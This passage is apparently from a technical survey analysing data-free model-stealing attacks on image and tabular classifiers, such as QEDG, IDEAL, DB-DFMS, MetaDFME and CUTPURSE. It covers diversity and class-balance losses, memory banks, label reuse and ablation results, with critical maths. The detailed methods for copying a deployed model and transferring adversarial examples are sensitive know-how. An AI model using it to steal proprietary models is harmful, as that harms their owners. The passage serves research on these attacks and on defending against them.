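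$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_k(x_i), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k \ln \alpha_k$$

The loss is 0 if the substitute confidently puts the whole batch in one class, -0.69 if it splits the batch evenly between two classes, and -2.30 if it spreads the batch evenly over ten. IDEAL uses the same loss divided by the number of classes.

Sanyal and colleagues added the loss to DFMS-HL because their generator initially made very few images of CIFAR-10 classes 1, 4 and 6 (cars, deer and frogs in the usual numbering). The class counts stayed uneven when they trained the generator without the loss and became nearly even with it. This imbalance does more harm when the target returns only hard labels, because the target then gives no probability for deer when queried with pictures of other animals.

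The class-balance loss raised the substitute's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about six percentage points, and changing the weight of this loss over a wide range made little difference. In this test, the target and substitute were both versions of AlexNet, an older image classifier, and the GAN-style loss used drawn shapes instead of photographs.

IDEAL draws its pseudo-labels evenly, but Zhang and colleagues observed that the substitute's predictions for the generated images still favoured some classes, so the loss is needed. They measured the effects of removing the loss and of keeping one generator throughout instead of starting each round with a new one. The ImageNet subset in their results has larger photographs in 12 classes.

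| Version of IDEAL | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 96.32% | 86.91% | 68.82% | 57.95% |
| Without the class-balance loss | 95.76% | 83.21% | 62.68% | 54.31% |
| Without fresh generators | 95.26% | 80.53% | 55.32% | 51.25% |

The loss again accounts for about six points on CIFAR-10 but has little effect on MNIST. QEDG has no such loss and relies on its pseudo-labels to balance the classes. The IDEAL results suggest that pseudo-labels alone may leave some classes with too few images.

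Starting each round with a new generator matters more than class balance on all four datasets. Zhang and colleagues explain that a generator that doesn't depend on the previous one can converge without long adversarial training. Another likely reason is that the queries are more varied. IDEAL uses its 250,000 queries on CIFAR-10 in 1,000 rounds of 250 images, and a loss computed on one batch doesn't penalize repeating images from earlier rounds. New random weights make such repetition less likely without requiring more queries.

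Even within a batch, the class-balance loss doesn't guarantee variety, because it depends only on the average prediction. Ten images, one for each class, reach the minimum if the generator repeats each of them 25 times. A batch of images on which the substitute is completely undecided reaches it too. A standard identity separates these two cases. With $H$ for entropy and $D$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

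$$H(\alpha) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H\big(s(x_i)\big) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(s(x_i)\,\|\,\alpha\big)$$

The average entropy measures how uncertain the substitute's predictions are for individual images, and the average divergence measures how much its predictions differ between images. The class-balance loss falls as the sum of the two rises, so a generator can lower it by making every image ambiguous or by making clear images of different classes. IDEAL's cross-entropy loss favours clear images, so its generator must rely mainly on the second method.

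### Label diversity without other losses

In *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024) argue that diversity across classes is the critical factor in data-free attacks. Their attack, DB-DFMS, trains the generator only on the class-balance loss, without pseudo-labels, a GAN-style loss or gradient estimates.

With soft labels and 20 million queries on CIFAR-10, DB-DFMS reached 88.5% accuracy, compared with the target's 93.0%. DFME reached 86.9%, and DFMS-SL, the soft-label version of DFMS-HL, reached 89.6%. DB-DFMS took about an hour, while DFMS-SL took almost three hours or more because it first prepares its generator and substitute on drawn shapes. Without this preparation, DFMS-SL fell to 84.9%.

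Liu and colleagues also compared several sources of queries for the same target, measuring diversity as the entropy of the target's predictions. They must have averaged the predictions before computing the entropy, because they report a value of 2.30 for CIFAR-10, and a good classifier is nearly certain about most individual CIFAR-10 images.

| Source of queries | Entropy | Accuracy of the copy |
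|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | 1.05 | 18.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1.10 | 36.9% |
| Random noise | 1.20 | 32.8% |
| DB-DFMS | 1.95 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.16 | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.30 | 92.5% |

Higher entropy goes with higher accuracy, except that house numbers and noise are reversed. The faces are real photographs and still produce a worse copy than noise, so realism alone isn't enough. But there are only six sources, and two of the three best are CIFAR-10 itself and a dataset from the same collection, which resemble the target's training images in many ways besides class balance. DB-DFMS is the strongest evidence for the argument because its images look nothing like photographs.

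DFME is evidence against it, because its copy is nearly as accurate even though its images have comparatively low entropy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that diversity is not the only factor and attribute DFME's success to its more difficult queries.

The generator's architecture also matters. When Liu and colleagues removed the convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring pixels and tend to produce smooth patterns, the attack did no better than random noise. The loss was the same, so it can produce useful queries only if the generator can make suitable images.

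Two variants of the loss test its two aims separately. One averages the entropy of the individual predictions, so it rewards only ambiguous images. The other replaces each prediction with its top class before averaging, so it rewards only differences in class between images. Both variants worked well, but the original loss gave the best results on all three datasets.

The good result for ambiguous images is surprising, because QEDG's harmony loss has a similar aim and produced a very poor copy when used alone. The type of label may explain the difference, since DB-DFMS receives soft labels, which are far more informative than hard labels where ten classes meet. DB-DFMS also has a query budget more than 600 times QEDG's, which leaves room for many uninformative queries.

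Another problem is that the formula for the variant based on top classes gives the generator no gradient to learn from, because the number of images in each class doesn't change when an image changes slightly. Either the code used a smooth approximation, or the generator kept its random starting weights and an untrained convolutional network made good queries. In the second case, part of DB-DFMS's success comes from the architecture rather than the loss.

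Liu and colleagues also tested a target trained on classes of uneven size, from 3,200 to 5,000 images each. DB-DFMS reached 78.3%, slightly more than DFME and DFMS-SL. The smallest class still had 7.8% of the images, so the test doesn't show how the loss performs when some classes are rare.

### QEDG's diversity loss

QEDG measures diversity on the images themselves instead of on the substitute's predictions. It treats each image as a long list of pixel values and compares the directions of these lists with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and -1 for opposite ones. Apart from a constant factor, the intended loss is

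$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(x_i, x_j), \qquad \cos(x_i, x_j) = \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j\rVert}$$

The paper's wording doesn't quite match this. Pei and colleagues call the function in the sum a dissimilarity but say it is cosine similarity. Taken literally, this reverses the sign and rewards the generator for making the same image repeatedly. Since the loss is supposed to spread the images out, they must have meant to penalize similarity.

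They also describe the loss as separating samples of the same class, although the sum runs over all pairs. In a large batch with ten equally common classes, only about one pair in ten belongs to the same class. If two nearly identical images get the labels "cat" and "dog", the attacker knows that the boundary passes between them. A loss over all pairs pushes such images apart, which a loss restricted to pairs of the same class would not do.

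### Spread without uniformity

Pei and colleagues claim that QEDG's queries align uniformly with the target's boundary. The diversity loss can't ensure this. To see why, scale each image to length 1 and call the result $u_i$. Scaling doesn't affect the cosines, and the squared length of the sum of all the vectors is

$$\Big\lVert \sum_{i} u_i \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert u_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} u_i\cdot u_j = N + \sum_{i \neq j}\cos(x_i,x_j)$$

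It follows that

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \Big\lVert \sum_{i} u_i \Big\rVert^2 - N$$

The loss therefore depends only on the sum of the vectors, and it reaches its minimum, $-N$, whenever that sum is zero. Evenly spaced vectors sum to zero, but so do many other arrangements.

Four points on a circle show the problem. If they form a square, the four pairs of neighbours each have a cosine of 0 and the two diagonal pairs each have a cosine of -1, for a total of -2 over the six pairs. If two points are at the top of the circle and two are at the bottom, the two pairs of coinciding points contribute +2 and the other four pairs contribute -4, which also totals -2. The loss is therefore the same for both arrangements, although the square gives an attacker four different queries and the other gives only two.

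The loss doesn't help a generator move from the clumps to the square either. The four points form two pairs of opposite points. One pair can rotate from the vertical to the horizontal while the other stays still, and the total remains -2 throughout.

Wang and Isola (2020) met the same difficulty in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*. They were training networks to turn images into useful lists of features, and wanted these feature vectors to spread evenly over a sphere. They point out that any distribution with a mean of zero optimizes the average dot product, which for vectors of length 1 is the average cosine. They say the same of Euclidean distances, but it holds only for squared distances. Without squaring, the six distances between four points on a circle of radius 1 add up to 9.66 for the square and 8 for the clumps.

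Their own loss uses a Gaussian potential, which falls rapidly as two points move apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \ln\, \mathbb{E}_{u,v}\!\left[e^{-t\lVert u-v\rVert^2}\right], \qquad t > 0$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are independent random draws from the feature vectors, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over these draws. Wang and Isola prove that only the uniform distribution on the sphere minimizes this average, and that the best arrangement of $N$ points approaches the uniform distribution as $N$ grows. The following totals compare the two measures over the six pairs of four points, with $t = 2$.

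| Four points on a circle | Sum of cosines | Sum of Gaussian potentials |
|---|---|---|
| All at one spot | 6 | 6 |
| Three together, one opposite | 0 | 3.00 |
| Two opposite clumps of two | -2 | 2.00 |
| Two pairs of opposite points, 45 degrees apart | -2 | 0.62 |
| Square | -2 | 0.07 |

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical points and −1 for opposite ones, so a pair of opposite points can cancel a pair of identical ones in the sum. Every term of the Gaussian potential is positive, so no other pair can cancel the 1 that two identical points add.

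For QEDG, the effect of the cosine loss depends on whether pixel values are centred on zero. If they are, an image and its photographic negative have a cosine of -1, and a generator that produced only these two, in equal numbers, would have the lowest possible diversity loss. The pseudo-labels rule this out because they require images of every class. But in principle, ten images, one for each class, could minimize all of QEDG's losses at once if their normalized pixel vectors summed to zero, however often the generator repeated them. None of the losses prevents such repetition, although the generator's random noise input makes exact repetition unlikely.

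If the pixel values run from 0 to 1 instead, no cosine can be negative. Two images of independent random noise have a cosine of about 0.75 because both have positive brightness everywhere. The loss reaches its minimum of zero only if no two images have a nonzero pixel in the same place. The loss does penalize clumps in this case, but the arrangement that minimizes it has no obvious connection to the boundary.

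The main benefit of the loss is probably that it keeps the generator from collapsing to a few similar images. Because each image has so many pixel values, two unrelated centred images are almost perpendicular, so going from identical to unrelated images lowers the average cosine from 1 to about 0. For a batch of 250, the lowest possible average is -1/249, or about -0.004, so the average can barely fall further once the images are unrelated. The loss therefore helps counter the harmony loss, which pulls images toward the junction of the classes, but it falls far short of ensuring uniform coverage.

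The Gaussian potential would also barely vary at this stage, since unrelated images are all about equally far apart. Wang and Isola apply it to learned features with far fewer dimensions, such as 128 in their experiments on STL-10, a set of photographs. Spreading queries evenly over the sphere of features would still not spread them evenly over a decision boundary, which occupies only part of that sphere.

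### Selecting from a pool of candidates

An attacker can also choose a well-spread set of queries after the generator has finished. Only images sent to the target model count against the query budget, so the generator can make many more images than the attacker can send. The attacker then needs a rule for choosing which ones to send.

The k-center rule picks $k$ candidates so that no candidate is far from the nearest pick. If $C$ is the set of candidates and $P$ the set of picks, it minimizes the covering radius

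$$r(P) = \max_{x \in C}\ \min_{p \in P}\ d(x,p)$$

where $d$ is a distance between inputs. Finding the best set exactly is very slow for large pools, but a simple procedure always gets within a factor of two of the smallest possible radius. It starts with any candidate and repeatedly adds the one farthest from all those already picked.

Suppose the candidates lie on a circle at 0, 5, 90, 180, 185 and 270 degrees, and the attacker can make four queries. Starting at 0, the procedure adds 180, the farthest candidate. The candidates at 5 and 185 are now 5 degrees from the nearest pick, while those at 90 and 270 are 90 degrees away, so the procedure adds 90 and 270 to form a square. Two picks at 0 and two at 180 would give an equally low sum of cosines.

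The k-center rule is common in active learning, the branch of machine learning that studies which examples are most worth labelling. According to *DeepTracer* (2025), a paper on tracing stolen models, the attack ActiveThief uses active learning with public images as queries. In a data-free attack, the pool of candidate queries would consist of generated images instead of ones the attacker has collected.

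The k-center rule and diversity losses have different weaknesses. The k-center rule can only pick from images the generator has already made, so it can't add variety if they all look alike. It also tends to pick outliers, because they lie far from everything else. A diversity loss changes what the generator makes but doesn't guarantee how far apart the images will be. The two could be combined, using the loss to create a varied pool and the k-center rule to remove near-duplicates.

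The attacker could also combine closeness with coverage more directly than by summing losses. They would first keep only candidates for which the substitute's two highest probabilities are nearly equal, then use the k-center rule to spread the queries over the part of the substitute's boundary that the pool reaches. Covering the whole boundary with a small radius would still be infeasible, because a surface in thousands of dimensions takes an enormous number of points to cover.

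### Pixel distance and distance along the boundary

Both cosine similarity and the k-center rule need a measure of how different two images are. QEDG compares pixels, but pixel difference does not reliably indicate distance along the boundary.

Straight-line distance can be a poor measure of how well queries are spread, partly because boundaries bend. Suppose the target returns "dog" inside a strip 10 units long and 0.1 units wide, and "cat" outside it. The midpoints of the two long sides are 0.1 units apart in a straight line, but the shortest path between them along the boundary is 10.1 units. Queries at these midpoints are near-duplicates when measured by straight-line distance, although locating one side of the strip doesn't reveal where the other side lies.

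Pixel measures can also give a large difference between images that a classifier barely distinguishes. In a checkerboard pattern with squares one pixel wide and values of -1 and 1, a one-pixel shift flips every sign, so the cosine between the two versions is -1, the lowest possible value. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so it may respond to both versions almost identically. A generator can therefore satisfy the diversity loss by shifting patterns or changing background colours, without reaching a new part of the boundary.

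Adversarial examples cause the opposite error. An adversarial example has a cosine similarity of almost 1 with the original image, but the decision boundary runs between them. Cosine similarity also ignores contrast when pixel values are centred on zero, so an image and a faded version of it have a similarity of exactly 1, even if the target model classifies only one of them as a cat.

Judging variety by eye has similar problems. Zhang and colleagues conclude from sample images that DFME and ZSDB3KD generate very similar patterns on MNIST and that IDEAL's images are more diverse. How varied the images look may have little to do with how many parts of the boundary they reach.

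A measure based on the substitute's predictions relates more directly to the boundary. With ten classes, the boundary has at most 45 pieces, one for each pair of classes that can tie for the top score. An attacker can record the substitute's top two classes for each query and count how many of the 45 pairs occur. This would show, for example, that a batch contains many images between cat and dog but none between cat and deer. It can't show where on the cat–dog piece the queries lie, because the probabilities may be the same at every exact tie between those two classes.

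The features in the substitute's last hidden layer can fill this gap. If $h$ is the list of features for an image, the last layer computes the score of each class as a weighted sum of $h$ plus a constant. Cat and dog therefore tie where

$$(w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}})\cdot h + (b_{\text{cat}} - b_{\text{dog}}) = 0$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the weights and constants of the two classes. The equation describes a flat surface. Requiring that no other class score higher only cuts off parts of this surface along straight edges, so a straight line between two points on the cat–dog piece stays on that piece. In feature space, the straight-line distance between two such points is therefore the distance along the substitute's boundary, however much the boundary bends in pixel space.

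Liu and colleagues examined queries in this way, but with the target's features, which they had because they had trained the target. They plotted 512 generated images from each of several attacks alongside the target's training data. On CIFAR-10, random noise lay apart from the training data, while images from DB-DFMS came closer to it. They made the plots with t-SNE, which compresses many dimensions into two and distorts distances, so the plots can't show how evenly the images cover the boundary.

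An attacker has only the substitute's features. If the substitute has missed the strip of dogs, it may give a point inside the strip and a point outside it almost the same features, and a rule that spreads queries by feature distance would discard one as a duplicate. Pixel distance doesn't depend on what the substitute has learned, so a rule that uses it can keep some of these queries.

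## Reusing answers, and what each part contributes

An attacker has to query the target only once to get a label but can train on that label any number of times. QEDG keeps every answer from the target for later rounds, and it reuses some of them as labels for altered images without querying the target again. This reuse can improve the copy even if the attacker chose the queries badly, so a fair test of boundary queries has to separate the effect of reuse from the effect of the generator's losses.

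### Forgetting earlier batches

A neural network uses the same parameters for every image, so training on one batch can undo what it learned from another, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose the substitute scores cat 0.3 higher than dog on a cat image from an early round. If a later batch is mostly dogs, training on it might raise the constant for dog by 0.2 and lower the one for cat by 0.2. The substitute then classifies the old image as a dog, by a margin of 0.1, and nothing in the new batch corrects the mistake.

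Data-free attacks are especially prone to forgetting. Yuan and colleagues explain that the substitute guides the generator, so the images change as the substitute improves, and the kinds of image it learned from early on may not appear again. In QEDG, the queries follow the substitute's boundary as it moves. If training on new images shifts a stretch of boundary that earlier answers had placed correctly, the attacker has to find that stretch again and query the target for new labels there.

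QEDG prevents this with a memory bank, which stores each generated image with the target's label. After every batch of queries, the substitute trains on the whole bank. A budget of 30,000 queries in batches of 256 gives about 117 rounds, so the substitute trains on the first batch 117 times and on the last batch once. On average, it uses each label 59 times. The bank needs little storage, since 30,000 CIFAR-10 images take up about 92 megabytes.

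DFHL-RS, the attack that shifts finished images toward the boundary, also has a memory bank, but it stores only the images, not their labels. Before reusing an image, the attacker alters it at random, shifts it toward the substitute's current boundary and queries the target again, since the old label might no longer fit. The bank therefore protects against forgetting but doesn't save queries. Its advantage is that the queries stay close to the boundary as the substitute changes, whereas an image in QEDG's bank was close to the boundary when the generator made it and may be far from it fifty rounds later.

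Neither paper's ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, includes a run without the bank. *CaBaGe* offers some evidence on how much stored answers can help. DisGUIDE, the attack with two substitutes, trains on three stored batches for every new one, and *CaBaGe* raised this to twelve while keeping the number of queries the same.

| Target | Three stored batches | Twelve stored batches |
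|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AlexNet | 18.11% | 74.10% |
| SVHN, AlexNet | 19.39% | 64.01% |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 79.96% | 88.37% |
| ImageNet subset, AlexNet | 18.92% | 43.11% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 24.73% | 26.25% |

These differences are larger than most differences between alternative loss functions. Some of the gain probably comes from longer training rather than from retaining earlier answers. With 25,000 queries in batches of 250, the attack on MNIST lasts 100 rounds, so the substitutes get 400 updates with three stored batches per round and 1,300 with twelve.

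More reuse doesn't always help. In a separate test on the VGG-16 classifier for SVHN, accuracy fell as the number of stored batches grew, which is hard to reconcile with the increase in the table. The choice of stored images matters too. The attack in *CaBaGe* draws equally from every class and, once the bank is full, tends to discard the easier images. Adding these rules to DisGUIDE raised accuracy from 11.35% to 48.58% for a simple MNIST network but lowered it from 38.94% to 27.13% for VGG-16 on the ImageNet subset. The bank holds a million images, so 25,000 queries can't fill it and the discarding rule never applies. The entire gain on MNIST must therefore come from balancing the classes. QEDG doesn't balance its bank, so if the target assigns most of the generated images to a few classes, those classes dominate every round of training.

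### Swings in accuracy

A bank of labelled images doesn't keep the copy's accuracy steady. DisGUIDE uses one, but *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* reports that its copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million.

The paper's own attack, MetaDFME, tries to reduce the differences between successive batches of images. It keeps a base generator with parameters $\theta$ and makes a temporary copy of it in each round. The copy trains for two steps on DisGUIDE's losses, which gives it the parameters $\hat\theta$, and then produces that round's queries. Afterwards the base generator moves part of the way toward the copy:

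$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon\,(\hat\theta - \theta)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, for example, it moves a tenth of the way. Changes that recur from round to round add up in the base generator, while changes that reverse cancel out. Each new copy therefore starts from patterns that have been useful in many rounds and needs little training to suit the current substitutes. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a model learns a starting point from which it can adapt quickly.

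MetaDFME trains its substitutes in the same way as DisGUIDE and also stores labelled images, so a comparison of the two mainly tests the change to the generator. On CIFAR-10, with 10 million hard-label queries, the mean accuracy and its 95% confidence interval in each quarter of the budget were:

| Part of the budget | DisGUIDE | MetaDFME |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 41.90% ± 3.48 | 54.39% ± 5.50 |
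| Second quarter | 61.20% ± 2.01 | 76.37% ± 0.46 |
| Third quarter | 73.40% ± 0.80 | 81.52% ± 0.25 |
| Fourth quarter | 80.94% ± 0.73 | 82.95% ± 0.35 |

MetaDFME was less steady than DisGUIDE at first but steadier from the second quarter on. It finished at 85.24%, and DisGUIDE at 81.82%. The final gap was 10.3 points on MNIST and 6.2 on CIFAR-100, but only 0.3 on SVHN.

The intervals are a rough measure of stability, since they describe variation within a quarter and therefore also widen when accuracy is rising. The paper measured accuracy every 200 rounds, or about 49 times per quarter at 256 queries a round. For 49 measurements, an interval of ±0.80 implies a standard deviation of about 3 points. The drop to 51.43% in the third quarter, 22 points below the mean, was therefore an extreme case.

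MetaDFME's advantage also depends on the number of training steps for the temporary copy, which the attacker can't tune without test data. With one step instead of two, the final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.00%, slightly below DisGUIDE's. With five steps it was 83.22%. The method also relies on useful images from different rounds having patterns in common, and the paper leaves open whether this holds for every dataset. A generator that keeps returning to the same patterns may also cover less of the boundary.

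QEDG has no such mechanism. Pei and colleagues nevertheless report that its accuracy rises steadily with the number of queries, while the accuracy of the attacks they compare it with fluctuates. This may be because QEDG trains on the whole bank in every round. DisGUIDE trains on only a few stored batches at a time, so its newest images carry more weight.

### Labels for altered images

Query-free augmentation gives QEDG labelled images that it never sends to the target. If the substitute's prediction for a stored image matches the stored label, the attacker flips the image horizontally or vertically, or rotates it, and trains the substitute on the altered version with the stored label. The altered version isn't added to the bank. If the prediction and label differ, the attacker leaves the image unaltered.

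IDEAL's published code queries the target to label altered images. According to *CaBaGe*, it sends flipped copies of each stored image, and shifted ones too for the CIFAR datasets, but counts them all as one query. With nine horizontal shifts, nine vertical shifts and a flip, one image can take 162 forms. When *CaBaGe* removed the alterations, IDEAL reached only 25.5% and 20.4% on two CIFAR-10 classifiers with 250,000 queries, compared with the 68.82% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for the same nominal budget. The classifiers weren't identical, and the corrected version lost both the extra labels and the variety in its training images, so the comparison can't show which loss lowered the results. QEDG's approach would keep the variety without the extra queries, provided the old labels are right.

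Pei and colleagues argue that the old labels are usually right because undisputed images lie far from the target's boundary, where a mild alteration won't change the class. They compared the target's labels for undisputed MNIST and CIFAR-10 images before and after the alterations, and a high share stayed the same. They consider DFHL-RS's stronger alterations too likely to change the label.

The check supports the practice better than it supports the explanation, because two models can agree on an image right next to the target's boundary. In the earlier example, the target switches from "cat" to "dog" at 4 and the substitute switches at 4.1. If queries are spread evenly within 0.05 of the substitute's boundary, the ones on which the models disagree lie between 4.05 and 4.1, on average 0.075 from the target's boundary. The ones on which they agree lie between 4.1 and 4.15, on average 0.125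 away, which is farther but still close.

The high share of unchanged labels conflicts with the generator's purpose. If the harmony loss places images close to the boundary, small changes should often push them across it and make the old labels wrong. The unchanged labels therefore suggest either that most undisputed images were not close to the target's boundary or that flips and rotations barely affect the target's output. A target could have learned to ignore horizontal flips, for instance, because developers often train image classifiers on flipped copies. If the harmony loss is a variance of probabilities, we would also expect the images to be away from the boundary, because a weight of 5 then makes the total loss lowest at a confident prediction.

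Handwritten digits show how the assumption can fail. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, and a mirrored 2 resembles a 5. These images lie well inside their classes, so a half turn can change an image's label even when the image is far from the boundary. CIFAR-10 images keep their true class when turned, since an upside-down truck is still a truck, but a target trained on upright photographs may not recognize it. The risk is smaller for QEDG's own images, which Pei and colleagues describe as lacking any semantic information, because many of them probably have no right way up.

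### Extra weight for disputed images

QEDG also gives disputed images more influence on training. For a stored image $x$ with the label $\hat y$, the substitute's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_S = \begin{cases} 5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clf}}(S(x), \hat y) & \text{if } S(x) \neq \hat y\\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{clf}}(S(x), \hat y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clf}}$ is the cross-entropy. If one image in five is disputed, these images account for 56% of the total weight instead of 20%. Cross-entropy already favours them, but only slightly when the substitute is nearly undecided. Suppose the target answers "dog" and the substitute gives dog a probability of 0.45 and cat 0.55. The push on the dog score is 0.55, which the factor raises to 2.75. Once the probability of dog passes 0.5, the image is no longer disputed and the push drops to less than 0.5. The substitute thus works hardest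 on the images it gets wrong and eases off as soon as it gets them right. If it later forgets one, the extra weight returns.

Pei and colleagues chose the factor on MNIST, where raising the weight of disputed images improved the substitute up to a point and then quickly made it worse. Altered images may be part of the reason, because the algorithm, read literally, applies the same rule to them. Suppose the attacker turns a 6 upside down and keeps the label "6", while the substitute correctly recognizes a 9. Because the prediction differs from the label, training pushes the substitute toward the wrong answer with five times the usual strength.

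### One round of QEDG

With all its parts in place, a round of QEDG on CIFAR-10 runs as follows.

1. The attacker picks pseudo-labels for a batch of 256 images and draws random noise for the generator.
2. The generator trains for a number of steps, which the algorithm leaves open, on the weighted sum of the cross-entropy, the harmony loss and the diversity loss:
$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clf}} + 5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} + 0.7\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$$
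All the gradients come from the substitute, so this step uses no queries.
3. The attacker sends each of the 256 images to the target once and receives a hard label.
4. The images and labels go into the memory bank. The pseudo-labels have served their purpose, and the substitute trains only on the target's answers.
5. The attacker goes through the whole bank and compares the substitute's current prediction for each image with the stored label. If they match, the substitute trains on a flipped or rotated version. If they differ, it trains on the original image with five times the weight.
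6. The attacker returns to the first step with the improved substitute and stops when the budget runs out.

The fifth step as printed replaces undisputed images with their altered versions, but Pei and colleagues' description of the method suggests that the substitute also trains on the originals. The difference matters if many old labels are wrong, because the originals would help correct the errors.

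### The ablation on CIFAR-10

Pei and colleagues ran QEDG on CIFAR-10 with different combinations of query-free augmentation, the harmony loss and the diversity loss.

| Parts in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Augmentation | 31.9% |
| Harmony loss | 23.1% |
| Diversity loss | 40.8% |
| Augmentation and harmony loss | 31.2% |
| Augmentation and diversity loss | 41.9% |
| Harmony loss and diversity loss | 38.8% |
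| All three | 43.8% |

Subtracting pairs of rows gives the change in percentage points from adding each part to the others.

| Part added | To augmentation | To harmony loss | To diversity loss | To both other parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | n/a | +8.1 | +1.1 | +5.0 |
| Harmony loss | −0.7 | n/a | −2.0 | +1.9 |
| Diversity loss | +10.0 | +15.7 | n/a | +12.6 |

The diversity loss contributes the most. It adds at least ten accuracy points in every comparison, and on its own it comes within three points of the complete method. Augmentation always helps, but it adds only about one point when the diversity loss is the only other part. The harmony loss, which QEDG uses to get close to the boundary, lowers accuracy in two of three comparisons and helps only when both other parts are present.

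It isn't clear why the harmony loss should need augmentation as well as diversity. It may make the generated images more alike, with the altered versions restoring some of the lost variety. The 1.9-point gain may also be due to chance. Pei and colleagues give a single figure for each combination, with no repeated runs or confidence intervals. *CaBaGe* ran each of its CIFAR-10 ablations nine times, and the 95% intervals around the means ranged from about ±1 to ±4 points. That implies a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 to 5.3 points between single runs, and a larger one for the difference between two runs. If QEDG varies as much, a 1.9-point gap between two single runs could easily disappear or change sign when the runs are repeated. The effect of the diversity loss is much better supported, because it is large and appears in all three comparisons.

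The table also lacks a run with none of the three parts, so we can't tell whether the harmony loss alone is useless or harmful, or how much of the diversity loss's 40.8% would remain without any new loss. The closest substitute is IDEAL, which reached 33.88% in the same paper's tests. The harmony loss alone scores more than ten points below that, but IDEAL had 50,000 queries and differs from QEDG in other ways.

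Results from other papers can't fill the gap. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that only a small fraction of the attacks can be compared with each other. The attacks assume different data, answers, architectures and query budgets, and few of the papers state their assumptions explicitly. An ablation within one paper is therefore usually the best evidence for the effect of a single loss function.

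The ablation has two more limits as evidence about closeness. The loss weights come from tests on MNIST, so a different weight for the harmony loss might work better on CIFAR-10. The ablation also lacks a count of disputed queries for each run, so the diversity loss may help partly by moving images toward parts of the boundary that the generator would otherwise miss.

### Coverage and boundary search on tabular data

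In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the contributions of coverage and closeness in a very different setting. Their targets classify rows of a table, such as census records or measurements of soil and climate, using simple models like logistic regression and decision trees. The attacker starts with a few real records from each class, knows what type of model the target is, and receives class probabilities. The attacker can usually make 1,000 queries.

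CUTPURSE builds on an earlier attack called Autolycus, which creates new queries by changing individual features of records it has already queried. These queries tend to stay near the starting records and cross a boundary only by accident. CUTPURSE adds two steps to correct this.

- **Coverage:** The attacker creates candidates by combining or altering known records, discards those that lie too far from the starting records, and chooses among the rest with the same procedure as for the k-center rule. At most 15 queries go into it.
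- **Boundary search:** The attacker takes two records that the target puts in different classes, makes a mixture of them, and runs a binary search between the mixture and one of the records, much as ZSDB3KD does between two images. The attacker does this for up to ten pairs.

The search locates the target's boundary, whereas QEDG's generator looks for the substitute's. The search needs only hard labels, but each crossing takes eight queries to find. The coverage step uses probabilities to avoid the boundary, since the attacker builds further queries only on candidates where the target's top probability is above 0.8.

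Magara and colleagues added the steps one after the other on five datasets and five types of model. Boundary search raised agreement between copy and target by 1.6 percentage points on average, and coverage then added 1.8. These gains differed greatly between types of model. Boundary search added 4.7 points for random forests, which combine many decision trees, and 2.5 for logistic regression. Coverage added 6.4 points for naive Bayes, which estimates how the features are distributed within each class and so needs examples from across each class.

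Most of the effect of coverage comes from one case, the naive Bayes model on the census data, where coverage improved the copy by about 34 points. Without that case, the average for naive Bayes would be about −0.5 points on the other four datasets, and the overall average would fall from 1.8 points to about 0.5 across the remaining 24 combinations of dataset and model. The figure for boundary search, as Magara and colleagues point out, also includes the effect of changing features in steps around quartile values, which Autolycus does too. They didn't test coverage without boundary search, so we can't tell from their results whether closeness depends on coverage, as it seems to in QEDG.

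A larger experiment, with ten splits of the data and a retrained target for each, measured the two steps only in combination. They added 5.9 points on datasets with continuous features but subtracted 1.7 points on datasets whose features are all categorical, where there is no meaningful midpoint to search. They also need enough queries. With 100 queries, CUTPURSE could use up to 55 on the two steps and did worse than Autolycus in some tests, but with 250 it did better than Autolycus in the examples that the paper reports.

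## Measuring how well the copy matches

Pei and colleagues judge copies by three measures: accuracy, agreement with the target, and the share of adversarial examples made using the copy that also fool the target. The same copies can rank differently depending on the measure. Their attacker wants a copy for crafting adversarial examples, so the last two measures matter more than accuracy.

### Accuracy and agreement

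Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the substitute gives the true class. Agreement, which many papers call fidelity, is the share for which it gives the same class as the target. For $N$ test inputs $x_i$ with true classes $y_i$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[S(x_i) = y_i], \qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[S(x_i) = T(x_i)]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

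Suppose the test set has 50 cats and 50 dogs, and the target misclassifies ten of each, for an accuracy of 80%. Copy A misclassifies ten other cats and ten other dogs. Its accuracy is also 80%, but it differs from the target on 40 pictures, so the agreement is 60%. Copy B repeats all 20 of the target's mistakes and also misclassifies five other cats and five other dogs. Its accuracy is 70%, and its agreement is 90%. Copy A is better for someone who wants a cheap classifier, while copy B is better for predicting what the target will do.

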